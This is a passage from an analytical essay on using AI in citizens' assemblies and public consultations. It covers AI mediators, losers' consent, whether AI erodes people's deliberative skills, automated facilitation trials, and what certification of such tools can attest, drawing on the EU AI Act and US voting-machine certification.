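The claim about algorithmic persuasion seems too strong. The group statements consist largely of what participants wrote, including their reasons, so a person who changes their mind after reading one may well have been persuaded by another participant's point, relayed by the AI. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that the effect comes from having a mediator rather than from AI in particular. Sætra's objection still holds, because a human mediator would also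 leave people without the experience of arguing with each other.

Some of the criticism applies to citizens' assemblies whether or not they use AI. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think that assemblies treat people as isolated individuals and sideline parties, unions and social movements. If they are right, an assembly with a human facilitator has the same defect, and adding a human reviewer to the AI would not help.

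The system's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), have replied to some of this in writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They say that common ground need not mean agreement on the issue. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the next meeting its agenda. They treat the AI's output as a proposal that people can amend or reject, and they think privacy helps because people may be franker when nobody in the room is judging them. They accept that the format loses much of the trust and empathy that come from meeting in person. Their reply about disagreement is only partly convincing, because the system selects the drafts it predicts people will endorse, so it would spell out a disagreement only if members were likely to prefer a draft that did so.

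*Habermolt* (2026) explores the opposite approach, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that an AI mediator saves the organisers' time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. Using representatives would remove most of the control that makes someone an author, since the person might never see the arguments or the text. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, concede that such an agent might follow a voter's preferences more faithfully than many politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they object that the agent works from what the person thought beforehand, so someone who never hears the other side has no chance to change their mind.

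AI could also join the discussion as a participant. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly asks what citizens may lose and gain when they deliberate with machines, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to how this affects the experience of citizenship.

### When everyone approves a text that nobody has read closely

Members' approval of the final text may not be enough to make it theirs, as an invented case shows. On the last afternoon, the bus panel receives a 6,000-word report that an AI has drafted from its discussions, with 30 recommendations. The first page contains a promise to protect access to the hospital. Members skim the rest, and all 40 vote in favour. Recommendation 23 is that the council withdraw any route that carries fewer than 15 passengers per trip. The AI included this because two members had suggested it on the first morning and nobody had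 objected. The next spring, the council cancels the hospital bus and cites recommendation 23 as the residents' own wish.

There is a case for holding the panel to its vote. People are bound by contracts they signed without reading, and legislators often vote on bills they haven't read. The members had the report in front of them and could have rejected it.

But neither comparison fits well. A contract mostly binds the person who signed it, and the passengers who lost their bus signed nothing. Legislators who don't read a bill rely on colleagues, staff and opponents who have, and voters can remove them. A panel member who doesn't read an AI's draft may have no such readers to rely on. The panel's view is worth citing only because its members thought about the question, and they didn't think about recommendation 23.

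Approval alone therefore isn't enough. The approvals in the Habermas Machine experiments are worth more than the bus panel's, because a 126-word statement takes about half a minute to read and the participants had already criticised an earlier version. The bus panel's 6,000-word report would take about 25 minutes to read, and discussing each recommendation for two minutes would take another hour.

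Even careful approval has limits, because people may accept a statement when they would have preferred another that they never saw. Lazar and Manuali argue that researchers rely too heavily on asking participants to ratify an AI's output afterwards. In the Generative Social Choice project, 84% of participants said that the statement the AI had assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali point to the other 16%, and expect that people would be choosier if more were at stake.

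Organisers could make the members' approval more meaningful while still using the AI's draft. Members could vote on each recommendation separately, and choose between two drafts wherever they had disagreed. A member, rather than the software, could explain each recommendation to the room. After the vote, the organisers could ask members whether the report would protect a route with few passengers. If most got this wrong, the council should not call recommendation 23 the residents' view. These steps take time, but the AI will have saved the members several hours of drafting.

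### Reasons that the losing side can examine

Lazar and Manuali worry mainly about the people who lose. They hold that one purpose of democracy is to give the losing side a clear reason to accept defeat. A majority vote does this well because everyone can see how it works. A mathematical formula for combining preferences also does this, because anyone can redo the calculation. When a language model writes the group's conclusion, there is no fixed rule to inspect, and a second run might produce a different text. The losers can't rule out that the model was biased or that someone tampered with it, which people would have a motive to do when a lot is at stake.

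In "Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?", Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali conclude that language models "should be kept well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They would instead use the models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. They don't object in principle to AI summaries of consultations, because better handling of public comments could serve democracy, but they would hold a machine to a higher standard of accuracy than a civil servant. They also doubt that AI-written compromises would achieve much, because politics doesn't seem to lack proposals, and a generated statement may be popular in an experiment because it is vague and has no real consequences.

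The Habermas Machine avoids part of this objection because its counting rule is public, and anyone with the ballots could repeat the count. But in the simulated election, the ballots are predictions from a model that nobody can fully inspect, and they eliminate 15 of every 16 drafts before a human sees them. Participants then cast real votes on the remaining drafts. The losers therefore have a much stronger complaint about the shortlist than about the final choice.

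Organisers could make the shortlisting more transparent. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the predicted rankings so that they can correct them. A city could also publish the discarded drafts, record the settings so that others can repeat the run, and let members add their own draft to the ballot. The losing side could then check at least as much as it can when a human drafts the text, since a human drafter's discarded versions normally stay private.

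All this gets harder with more participants. Tessler and colleagues point out that newer models could process a thousand opinions at once, but at 65 words each, anyone who wanted to check the result would have to read 65,000 words, which would take more than four hours. The later Knight Institute paper suggests working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. Groups of ten tables would then merge their statements, and a last round would merge the ten results. Each person could read the other opinions at their table, the ten statements from their group of tables and the ten from the last round, about 3,100 words or 12 minutes of reading.

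This makes the process much easier to follow, but it could be worse for small minorities. If 20 of the 1,000 residents were worried about the hospital and sat at 20 different tables, each would be the only one of ten people to raise it. If every table left out concerns raised by only one person, the hospital concern would be lost after the first layer, although 20 people had raised it.

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as fair. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing other people's reasons increases it. They asked 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then told every participant that the decision had gone against them. About half first explored a display of other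 participants, arranged by how much they supported the proposal, with recordings of them talking about their experiences.

The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it came about by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.06). People's opinions of the proposals barely changed, so they seem to have accepted the result without being persuaded to favor it.

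About half the participants had also given a 45-minute interview to an AI, and they felt more heard. But the display increased their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus an interaction effect of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process may have been more resentful about losing. This is a concern for deliberation, because members of an assembly put in far more than 45 minutes.

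To convince all participants that their side had lost, the study's researchers chose which profiles each person saw, so that supporters of a proposal saw a crowd that opposed it and opponents saw a crowd that supported it. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, and one was reassured by hearing their own recording in the display. Trust rose even though the balance of opinion among these real people was false. A council could raise trust the same way, deliberately or not, by publishing moving stories from an unrepresentative set of comments. Somebody independent therefore has to be able to check the reasons given to residents against the full record.

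### Someone who can answer for the result

Councillors who adopt a panel's recommendations answer to voters for them, whether people or AI wrote the draft. But AI drafting can leave councillors unable to explain a decision. If a resident asks why the hospital bus was cut, the councillor can refer them to the panel, but if the panel's members can only say that they approved a draft the software wrote, neither they nor the councillor can give the reason.

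One objection is that officials already answer for what software does without explaining each result. When an algorithm selects an assembly's members, the organisers answer for the quotas and the method, and nobody expects them to justify each name. Perhaps a council could answer for an AI-written statement in the same way, by showing that it chose a good tool and ran it properly.

The comparison fails because a recommendation is supposed to have reasons behind it, while a lottery isn't supposed to have a reason for picking one volunteer over another with the same characteristics. Showing that the software ran correctly is therefore enough to defend the draw, but not to defend a recommendation to cut a bus service.

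The objection works better for the earlier steps. A finance director answers for a company's accounts without checking every invoice, because the director can point to controls and audits. Given good evidence that a tool sorts comments well, an official could answer for its sorting of 10,000 comments in much the same way, without anyone approving each label. But for each text on which a decision rests, someone with the power to reject it must adopt it and understand it well enough to defend it line by line. This requires far fewer checks than "a human in the loop" suggests, though each is more demanding than a signature.

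Existing documentation is vague about who the human overseer would be. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample information sheet for the Habermas Machine. According to the sheet, human oversight is still important for keeping the process fair, dealing with unforeseen problems and interpreting the results in context. The entry doesn't name a responsible role or office. A city using such a system would have to assign the role before the first session, since people are unlikely to volunteer after something has gone wrong.

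### What the public accepts

Whether or not these arguments succeed, a process can hardly belong to residents who refuse to take part in it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans, then asked how interested the person would be in joining and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

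People were less willing to join when AI did the task, and they expected lower quality. Willingness fell by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations), which are clear but fairly small drops. People were especially wary of AI for summarising, structuring and combining arguments, the jobs that specialists consider most promising. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same.

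People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no drop, while the rest were more reluctant. This difference could skew an assembly's membership before any AI is used. If half of residents distrust AI, and 4% of them volunteer compared with 5% of everyone else, sceptics would make up 44% of the volunteers. They would then fill about 18 seats on a panel of 40 instead of 20. Organisers could correct this by asking volunteers what they think of AI and setting a quota, as they do for age and district.

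These answers were about hypothetical events, and people who had used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those written by a human. Experience may well reduce the reluctance. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people invited will have no such experience, so their first impression decides whether they come. The survey covers one country, and opinions about AI may have changed since early 2025.

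Neither this survey nor the study of losers' consent tested whether a human reviewer would restore trust. The German respondents compared a task done by AI with the same task done by a person. None of them saw the version most guidance recommends, in which AI does the work and a person checks it. Adding that third version to the survey would be simple. If the reviewer restored all the lost willingness, the gain would be about 0.3 points.

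What respondents heard about the reviewer would also matter. Telling them that "a member of staff checks every result" might raise their trust even if the reviewer does very little. In a more useful experiment, researchers would tell some respondents what share of the AI's errors the reviewer catches, and see whether they still found the check reassuring.

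## What citizens lose when AI does the work of deliberating

A third argument for keeping people involved is that taking part in deliberation may teach them to weigh evidence, listen to opponents and reach a shared judgement. This argument would still apply if AI made no mistakes and citizens approved every word of the result. An AI that does these tasks for people could produce a good report but leave them no better at deliberating. In an extreme case, software would simulate a population and predict what it would conclude, and citizens would learn nothing from the process even if the prediction were right.

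More oversight by staff doesn't answer this argument. If an AI writes the bus panel's recommendations and an official corrects every line, the official gets some practice in judging transport policy, but the 40 residents get none in reconciling their own views. The argument applies mainly to assemblies and other live discussions. It hardly applies to tools that sort written comments, because residents who respond to a consultation never did the sorting themselves.

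### Seven capacities and two kinds of tool

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of the argument in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. They call the capacities people use to deliberate "muscles" because people build them through exercise and lose them without it. For each one, they describe uses of AI that would replace it and uses that would strengthen it.

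| Capacity | What people do | AI that replaces it | AI that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Examine their own values and stay open to changing their minds | Infers their position from demographic data | Asks them what they value before the discussion |
| Reasoning | Weigh evidence and competing claims | Presents ready-made conclusions | Turns a dense briefing into a podcast or video |
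| Dialogue | Listen, respond and give reasons | Writes their contribution for them | Translates other speakers live |
| Vulnerability | Share feelings, tolerate conflict and take in other people's experiences | Softens harsh remarks before anyone else reads them | Points out a strong objection that the group has ignored |
| Collaboration | Turn individual views into a shared judgement | Tells the group "what you said" | Drafts a summary for the group to revise |
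| Imagination | Picture alternatives clearly enough to discuss them | Describes the future for them | Finds places that have tried something similar |
| Facilitation | Guide a discussion fairly and help others learn to do so | Decides who speaks and when | Privately prompts a novice facilitator |

The scientist David Krakauer distinguishes complementary tools from competitive ones. A tool is complementary if the user's skill persists without it, as arithmetic does after training with an abacus, and competitive if the skill gets worse once the tool is gone. Researchers can, in principle, test which kind a tool is.

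The difference between the two kinds can be small, as the collaboration row shows. Suppose the bus panel has transcripts from five tables after a day of discussion. The software groups everything into themes overnight, and the next morning the organisers present the list as what the panel said. Members can correct it, but the software has already settled whether hospital access is a topic of its own or part of a debate about costs. The members could usefully have argued about that question themselves. A facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that grouping ideas is "the heart of the process", and others said that the room loses energy when AI does it.

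In the other version, each table gets a rough summary of its own discussion, and the members do the grouping and decide what matters most. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, did something similar in seven languages. At the end of the day, members received a summary in their own language, reviewed by a facilitator, so that everyone could start from the same account. The assembly used Dembrane, whose chief executive is one of the paper's four authors, so some caution about the paper's examples is reasonable.

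Both versions could use the same model and almost the same prompt, but they leave different work for the members. If tired members accept the rough summary as it stands, the second version is no different from the first in practice.

Chwalisz and colleagues think people lose almost no useful practice when AI handles transcription, translation and scheduling. People lose some when it drafts a first summary or a shortlist of questions for experts, which may be acceptable for the sake of speed or including more people. But in their view, if AI facilitates the discussion or makes sense of it for the members, the exercise is no longer deliberation. They leave open the hard case of a tool that produces a measurably better recommendation, which members understand but could not have written. The bus panel might reasonably accept such a recommendation about the safety of a junction but refuse one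 about which neighbourhood should lose its bus.

### How much of the claim researchers have measured

Some evidence suggests that citizens build skills by taking part in deliberation. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) cites research, including a 2025 meta-analysis, that associates participation with greater political knowledge and better reasoning.

There is much less evidence that AI takes these gains away. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few tools have been through Krakauer's test, so they mostly reason about each tool's likely result. They hypothesise that decisions are sounder when people exercise these capacities, and list ways of measuring the capacities as future work. The closest test they cite is a 2026 experiment in which people used AI for ten minutes on maths and reading comprehension, then did worse when they lost access to it. Those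 are short tasks that people do alone, and listening to a neighbour may not work the same way. *Human-Centered AI for Democracy* (Mariani, Sacco and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of the wider research on AI and democracy also emphasises potential and design over deployment and long-term effects.

Most assembly members will attend only one assembly in their lives, so AI can deprive them of practice but can't erode a habit they never had. Professional facilitators work in assemblies regularly, so if AI does weaken deliberative skills, the decline would probably show up first among them.

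One experiment has tested a use of AI meant to strengthen people's ability to deliberate. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason, without offering its own opinions. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed a policy by text in 391 groups of three, without AI. The policies included work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes.

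A language model scored the messages on qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, which scored 0.38 higher than the video groups. Writing without AI produced no detectable improvement in the discussions and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, so it is not necessarily better practice.

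The chatbot's benefit lasted after people stopped using it, as Krakauer's test requires, but it was measured only in a discussion held almost immediately afterwards. Li and colleagues did not check whether participants argued any better a month later. The same model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured the style of argument the chatbot had encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely. By the end, the three groups gave similar answers to most questions about their own attitudes.

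The chatbot does not seem to have pushed people towards a conclusion. More of the people who used it changed their minds before the discussion, but by the end views had shifted by about the same amount in all three conditions, roughly 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues warn that ordinary chatbots, which are built to answer questions, might not have the same effect.

A tool that asks people questions can still do their thinking for them if it also writes up their answers. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop a reflection tool for assemblies in Japan, calls this danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). The software turns a person's half-formed thoughts into a coherent position, and the person mistakes it for their own.

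### Letting participants question the system

To address these risks, Ohren and colleagues propose "democracy in the loop", in which the participants themselves examine the AI system, argue about it and adjust it during the process. They think a human in the loop is a weak safeguard in a democratic process, because one operator stands in for everybody and usually has no power to challenge the system's basic assumptions.

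To encourage this, the designers slow things down on purpose, using what Ohren and colleagues call "meaningful frictions". Most software is designed so that people don't have to think about how it works, and these obstacles give them a reason to.

They tried this in four workshops in October and November 2024. About 30 people took part in Brussels, mostly from policymaking bodies and civil society organisations. Kraków had 16 economics students, Madrid had 12 adults recruited with the help of a non-profit, and Dublin had 12 people from technology and design. Each group met for two and a half to five hours to discuss how the EU could support workers as AI changes the labour market.

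The groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants had to agree on a question, which a facilitator typed in, and the answer appeared on a shared screen for them to criticise. The chatbot drew on ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten news articles, and participants could see this list and choose sources from it. Each person also took a 30-question quiz that assigned them one of eight labels, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", and the label changed how the chatbot framed its answers. Commercial websites build similar profiles but rarely show them to users.

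Because groups had to agree on a question, they discussed what they wanted to know before they argued about solutions. Many people disliked the labels, which they found crude and polarising. Participants in Kraków dismissed government sources, while some in Madrid were uneasy about news articles, so a single list of "trusted" sources would have suited neither city. Groups also noticed omissions and contradictions in the AI's answers, which the designers had deliberately made bland. In Madrid and Kraków, people asked about problems in their own cities, but the tool couldn't answer those questions.

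These observations are promising, but the workshops weren't designed to show what caused them. Ohren and colleagues relied on field notes and hour-long conversations with the facilitators afterwards, and were assessing a tool their own project had built. No comparison group had the same discussion with an ordinary chatbot or without AI. The topic was AI, so participants had a reason to be critical before any slowdown took effect, and many worked or studied in related fields. Ohren and colleagues write that people met the obstacles with curiosity rather than frustration, but also that some unplanned glitches were more frustrating than useful.

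Participants also had only partial control. They could choose sources and reject answers, but the designers decided where the obstacles went, and Ohren and colleagues accept that a badly designed obstacle could manipulate people. The method doesn't save much labour either. They conclude that human facilitators are still essential and need to be able to question the technology as rigorously as the policy. A council could still easily copy the practice of having participants agree on a shared question. If the bus panel had to agree on what to ask an AI about the hospital route, members would at least find out that they wanted to know different things.

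### Human facilitators and automated ones

Technology companies and researchers try to automate facilitation more often than any other capacity, because trained facilitators are scarce. Chwalisz and colleagues object to software that gives everyone equal speaking time, as they say Stanford University's platform does, because some people need longer to make a point and others listen for an hour before they say anything. They also ask how software would respond when somebody bursts into tears, which they say happens fairly often in assemblies.

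The platform's developers see it as a way for groups to run their own discussions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) says it works best for video discussions of 8 to 15 people. The software manages the speaker queue and the agenda, and privately prompts people who have been quiet, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has barely discussed. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

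Two randomised trials have compared the Stanford platform with human moderators. In Finland, researchers assigned people to discuss with a human moderator in person, with a human moderator by video, or on the platform without one. Participants' opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. A trial in Nepal, which used an audio-only version of the platform, had mostly the same result. Both trials were still under review when Gelauff and colleagues reported them.

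These results are good evidence that a simple automated moderator need not change what a group concludes. They aren't evidence about participants' skill at arguing, because people can change their minds after hearing good arguments without getting better at making them. The trials also don't show that AI facilitators that summarise discussions and comment on them are safe, because the platform does much less than they do.

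Few controlled studies compare those more active AI facilitators with human ones. Alsobay and colleagues ran one such experiment, and neither kind of facilitator significantly changed groups' decisions. The Google DeepMind study of charity donations gives limited evidence about participants' reasoning skills. Parisi and colleagues counted 636 cases in which its principles-based facilitator responded to hasty agreement or missing reasons, yet participants used words like "because" and "therefore" about as often with it as with the facilitator that only summarised. Counting words is a crude way to measure reasoning, and five minutes is a short time to learn anything, but the study gives no sign that asking for reasons produced more of them.

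Camden Council in London relied on this kind of software when it tested a method called Waves with the think tank Demos. From September 2025 to March 2026, they used it to consult residents on the future of adult social care, with a delivery budget of £31,500, excluding staff time. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases. More than 1,200 residents answered a question online, 41 joined a panel to learn and deliberate, more than 550 people commented on the panel's early findings, and 30 panel members returned to agree on their final expectations.

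For part of the second phase, the panel used PSi, an audio platform meant to let small groups run their own discussions. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some groups sat in silence at first but improved over time. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their views. Quieter people still struggled, and several participants found discussions of 10 to 15 minutes too long, a complaint Demos says is rare with a trained facilitator. Demos concluded that "the jury's still out" on doing without one.

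The council, however, found PSi "not fit for our purpose", because staff still had to help run the discussions and participants found Zoom easier to use. The panel also had to rank 71 proposed actions on PSi in ten-minute rounds, so members may not have discussed them all, and the council accepts that the exercise lacked rigour. Participants hardly used a separate AI tool for questions about social care. The council went back to Zoom for the last phase, and all the participants then said they had been able to share their opinions. This result is hard to compare with the 83% to 93%, because 11 of the 41 panel members had left and those who stayed were probably the most satisfied.

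The groups that "got better at it" complicate the argument from skill. Chwalisz and colleagues say that a human facilitator who does all the work can also leave a group unable to run its own discussions, and that the best facilitators gradually step back. By that standard, residents may have learned more about facilitation from an awkward discussion they ran themselves on PSi than from a smooth one led by a professional, though the people who were too nervous to speak lost out.

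AI could also help to train more facilitators. *FaciliTrain* (2026) describes a system that lets people practise on simulated groups of AI personas that argue about immigration. Its controlled pilot compared six people who received AI feedback with six who didn't, far too few to show whether the training works.

### The case for a cheaper assembly for more people

Supporters of AI can also use the argument from skill. Even if deliberation is good training, most citizens get none of it, because assemblies are so expensive that few people are invited. Online discussion would be cheaper to expand, since each new group would need server capacity instead of a venue and a moderator. Gelauff and colleagues suggest that it could train the "democratic muscle" of large numbers of people, and they revive an earlier proposal for a national day of deliberation before elections.

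Online processes also reach people who would otherwise be left out. Some Camden panel members said they could only take part because the panel was online. Of the residents who answered the first question, 59% had never taken part in a council decision before, though the advertising and a £1,000 prize draw may explain some of that. AI translation can let someone join who couldn't otherwise have followed the discussion, and without it that person would get no practice at deliberating.

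Suppose a council can afford either an assembly of 50 people who each deliberate for 40 hours, or an online event in which 5,000 people each spend two hours in AI-run groups. The assembly provides 2,000 hours of practice and the online event 10,000. By this rough calculation, the online event builds more skill in total if an hour of it teaches people more than a fifth as much as an hour in the assembly.

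That may be harder to achieve than it sounds, because the calculation assumes that people learn at a steady rate. If most of the first two hours is spent on introductions and fixing microphones, the event could teach 5,000 people almost nothing. Chwalisz and colleagues expect 50 people who meet over many weekends to exercise their capacities more thoroughly than 1,000 people in a short online session, but they haven't measured this either.

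Reaching more people also doesn't guarantee that they deliberate. In Camden, the 1,200 residents in the first phase spent an average of 11 minutes each, or about 220 hours in total, and the 550 in the third phase spent about 95 hours in total. They typed answers, and those in the first phase also voted on other people's, but they didn't talk to anyone. The 30 panel members spent a combined total of about 360 hours in the final phase alone. The mass phases widened participation, but the panel got most of the practice in deliberating.

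Online events have their own barriers. Gelauff and colleagues note that some people lack a quiet room or confidence with technology, and say they haven't been able to reproduce online the friendships that form over coffee and shared meals. Announcing that AI will run the event may also put people off, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the Germans they surveyed were less willing to join a deliberation when AI did the work.

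Researchers could test which side is right by randomly assigning volunteers to an AI-run discussion, a human-run one or none. Six months later, they would invite everyone back to discuss a new topic without AI, and judges who don't know who was in which group would score the conversations. The Finnish trial already has people who deliberated with and without human moderators, so its researchers could start by inviting them back.

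## What certification can and cannot attest

Better testing could weaken one argument for human checking, that AI tools make errors. If an independent body showed that a consultation tool rarely misreports comments, a city could reasonably spend less time checking its output. But vendors can use "certified" loosely, and even a strict certificate is based on tests done before the tool has handled the city's comments. The closest civic precedent is voting equipment, which American officials certify before elections and some states still check against paper ballots afterwards.

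### Certificates, scores, audits and licences

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as an independent body's "written assurance that the product, service or system in question meets specific requirements". The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) uses this definition. Vendors may offer a city several other kinds of evidence that sound similar to certification.

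| | Who produces it | What it covers | Example for the bus consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Anyone who runs the test | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | The model scores 0.82 on a public set of labelled comments |
| Developer's own assessment | Whoever built the tool | Whatever the developer chose to test | The vendor reports that its customers' staff kept 93% of the labels |
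| Audit | Ideally an outsider | What the system did in a particular case or period | An auditor rereads 300 of the city's comments |
| Certification | An independent body | Whether one version meets stated requirements for a stated use | A certifier approves version 4 for English consultations |
| Licence | A government | Whether anyone may legally sell or use the system | The state bans councils from using unlicensed tools |

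A benchmark score has no pass mark, so the buyer has to decide whether 0.82 is good enough. The teams that built the British government's two consultation tools also evaluated them and chose the tests. An audit examines one consultation after it has happened, whereas a certifier tests a tool and predicts that it will work in future consultations.

A certificate can become a licence if a law requires it. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting machines, and manufacturers take part voluntarily. But according to the EAC (2025), nearly 93% of states, the territories and Washington, DC, require some form of testing and certification. In a state that requires the EAC certificate, a manufacturer can't sell its machines without one.

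### The parts of a certificate

A certificate that a city could rely on would need a requirement, a test, an independent certifier, a fixed version, a stated use, an expiry date and grounds for withdrawal. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* describes a scheme for certifying voting systems that has all of these except an expiry date.

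Many of the requirements in the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) are too general to test directly, so the EAC breaks them down into specific conditions that a laboratory can check. A certifier of consultation tools would have to do the same. For example, it could turn "respects minority views" into a requirement that the tool find at least 90% of the comments on any theme that 1% of people raise.

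Private laboratories run the tests. The EAC accredits them after a government standards institute has reviewed their competence. The EAC also approves their test plans and reports. Before it gets a certificate, a manufacturer must correct every fault, including minor ones such as typographical errors in the documentation.

The certificate covers only the configuration the laboratory tested, and any change the EAC has not authorised makes it void. To enforce this, the laboratory deposits the software in a repository, and the manufacturer supplies a tool that lets officials confirm that a machine in the field is running the same files.

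A city would find it hard to check that an AI consultation tool matches the certified version, because the tool may send comments over the internet to a model that another company runs, and the city cannot inspect that company's files. It could do this check by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. The certified version would also have to include the vendor's instructions to the model, because rewording them can change which themes the tool finds.

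Certification is also slow. The EAC adopted the current guidelines, VVSG 2.0, in February 2021, and issued the first certificate under them in July 2025, according to its slides (EAC, 2026). The manufacturer applied for approval of a modified version of the certified system in August 2025 and received it in June 2026, according to EAC records. A standard for consultation tools written in February 2021 would have predated ChatGPT by nearly two years. If every new model version took ten months to approve, councils would have to choose between an old certified model and a newer, uncertified one.

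The stated use matters because a tool that sorts short English comments well may do badly on Welsh letters or recordings of an assembly. The EAC lets state and local officials decide whether a certified voting machine complies with their laws and suits their voters, and it prohibits manufacturers from presenting a certificate as an endorsement.

Most certificates last for a set period and then have to be renewed, according to the Forum, but the EAC's do not expire. Under the EAC's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy*, systems certified to an old version of the guidelines stay certified, and counties can still buy them. According to ES&S's *VVSG FAQ*, all of the manufacturer's machines in use today are certified to VVSG 1.0, which dates from 2005. An old certificate may be tolerable for a scanner that counts marks on paper, but a language tool's certificate would go out of date faster because the topics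 and wording of public debate change.

The EAC can withdraw a certificate if a system does not meet the guidelines, if someone has modified it without permission, or if the manufacturer has broken the scheme's rules in a way that puts the system's quality in doubt. The manufacturer first gets a chance to fix the problem. The system stays certified throughout, and the EAC keeps a formal investigation confidential until its report is complete. If officials found a fault in September, the machine could still count votes in November with a valid certificate. A city checking whether its consultation tool was still certified would also want to know about open investigations.

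### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment to check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. In most cases this is not certification, because no independent body takes part. *Article 43* of the Act requires providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of the high-risk list to use "internal control", including those in point 8, which covers justice and democratic processes.

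According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the provider confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. The maker of a voter advice application would therefore assess its own product.

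Outside assessment is compulsory only for some systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must use a notified body, an assessor approved by national authorities, if they have not fully applied official standards. For products under other EU safety laws, those laws determine who does the assessment. Self-assessment is the rule for points 2 to 8 of the Act's high-risk list, so the Forum's paper is wrong about most of the list when it states that the Act requires third-party assessment of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment that delayed the high-risk duties, published on EUR-Lex, kept this rule, since the only paragraph of Article 43 it changed was the one about products under other EU safety laws.

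The Commission can change this without a new law. It must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

Even a rigorous outside assessment would not remove the need for human oversight, because Article 14 makes oversight one of the requirements the provider has to meet. The Article, which Langer and colleagues reprint, also directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including the one on accuracy. So lawmakers expected even a fully compliant system to leave some risk for people to deal with. The Article allows the amount of oversight to vary with the risk, so good test results could support a case for lighter oversight, but not for none.

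Self-assessment is a particularly weak guarantee that human oversight is effective, because there is no agreed test of effectiveness and providers have little reason to apply a strict one to themselves. Most tools for consultations and assemblies are not on the high-risk list, so their makers are not required to do even a self-assessment.

### Why certified voting machines still need paper ballots

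Computer scientists have argued for 20 years that a voting machine's certificate can't show that an election result is right. Yet voting machines look easier to certify than consultation tools, because every vote has a correct answer.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, considered touchscreen machines that stored votes only in their own memory. To believe the result, voters had to trust that programmers had written and tested the software well, that the machine was running the certified version, and that nobody had tampered with it. Checks on installed software can confirm only that a machine is running the version the laboratory tested, which may still contain errors. In one case, a machine that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes could hold only 3,000. The election lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of it.

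Finding every error in a large program is impossible or extremely expensive, so more testing does not solve the problem. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, estimate that commercial software has 100 to 1,000 bugs per million lines. At that rate, a 50-million-line operating system, like one used in some voting machines, would have 5,000 to 50,000 bugs.

Rivest and Wack proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an unnoticed fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. If a system is strongly software-independent, officials can also correct the result without rerunning the election. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner are software-independent because people can recount them without trusting the scanner, but a touchscreen machine with no paper record is not.

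Certifiers later adopted this idea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025), a voting system must be software-independent to be certified under VVSG 2.0. In practice, it must use a paper record that voters can verify, because no product on the market uses the permitted cryptographic alternative. Certification now covers whether officials can detect a failure as well as whether the machine works.

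#### A record that people could check, but don't

Voters often don't check the paper record of their votes. Some machines let voters choose on a touchscreen and then print a ballot for them to check. In a 2018 election in Tennessee, researchers found that 47% of voters did not look at the printout, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had 18 contests. In a later experiment, researchers set machines to print one wrong vote on every ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed.

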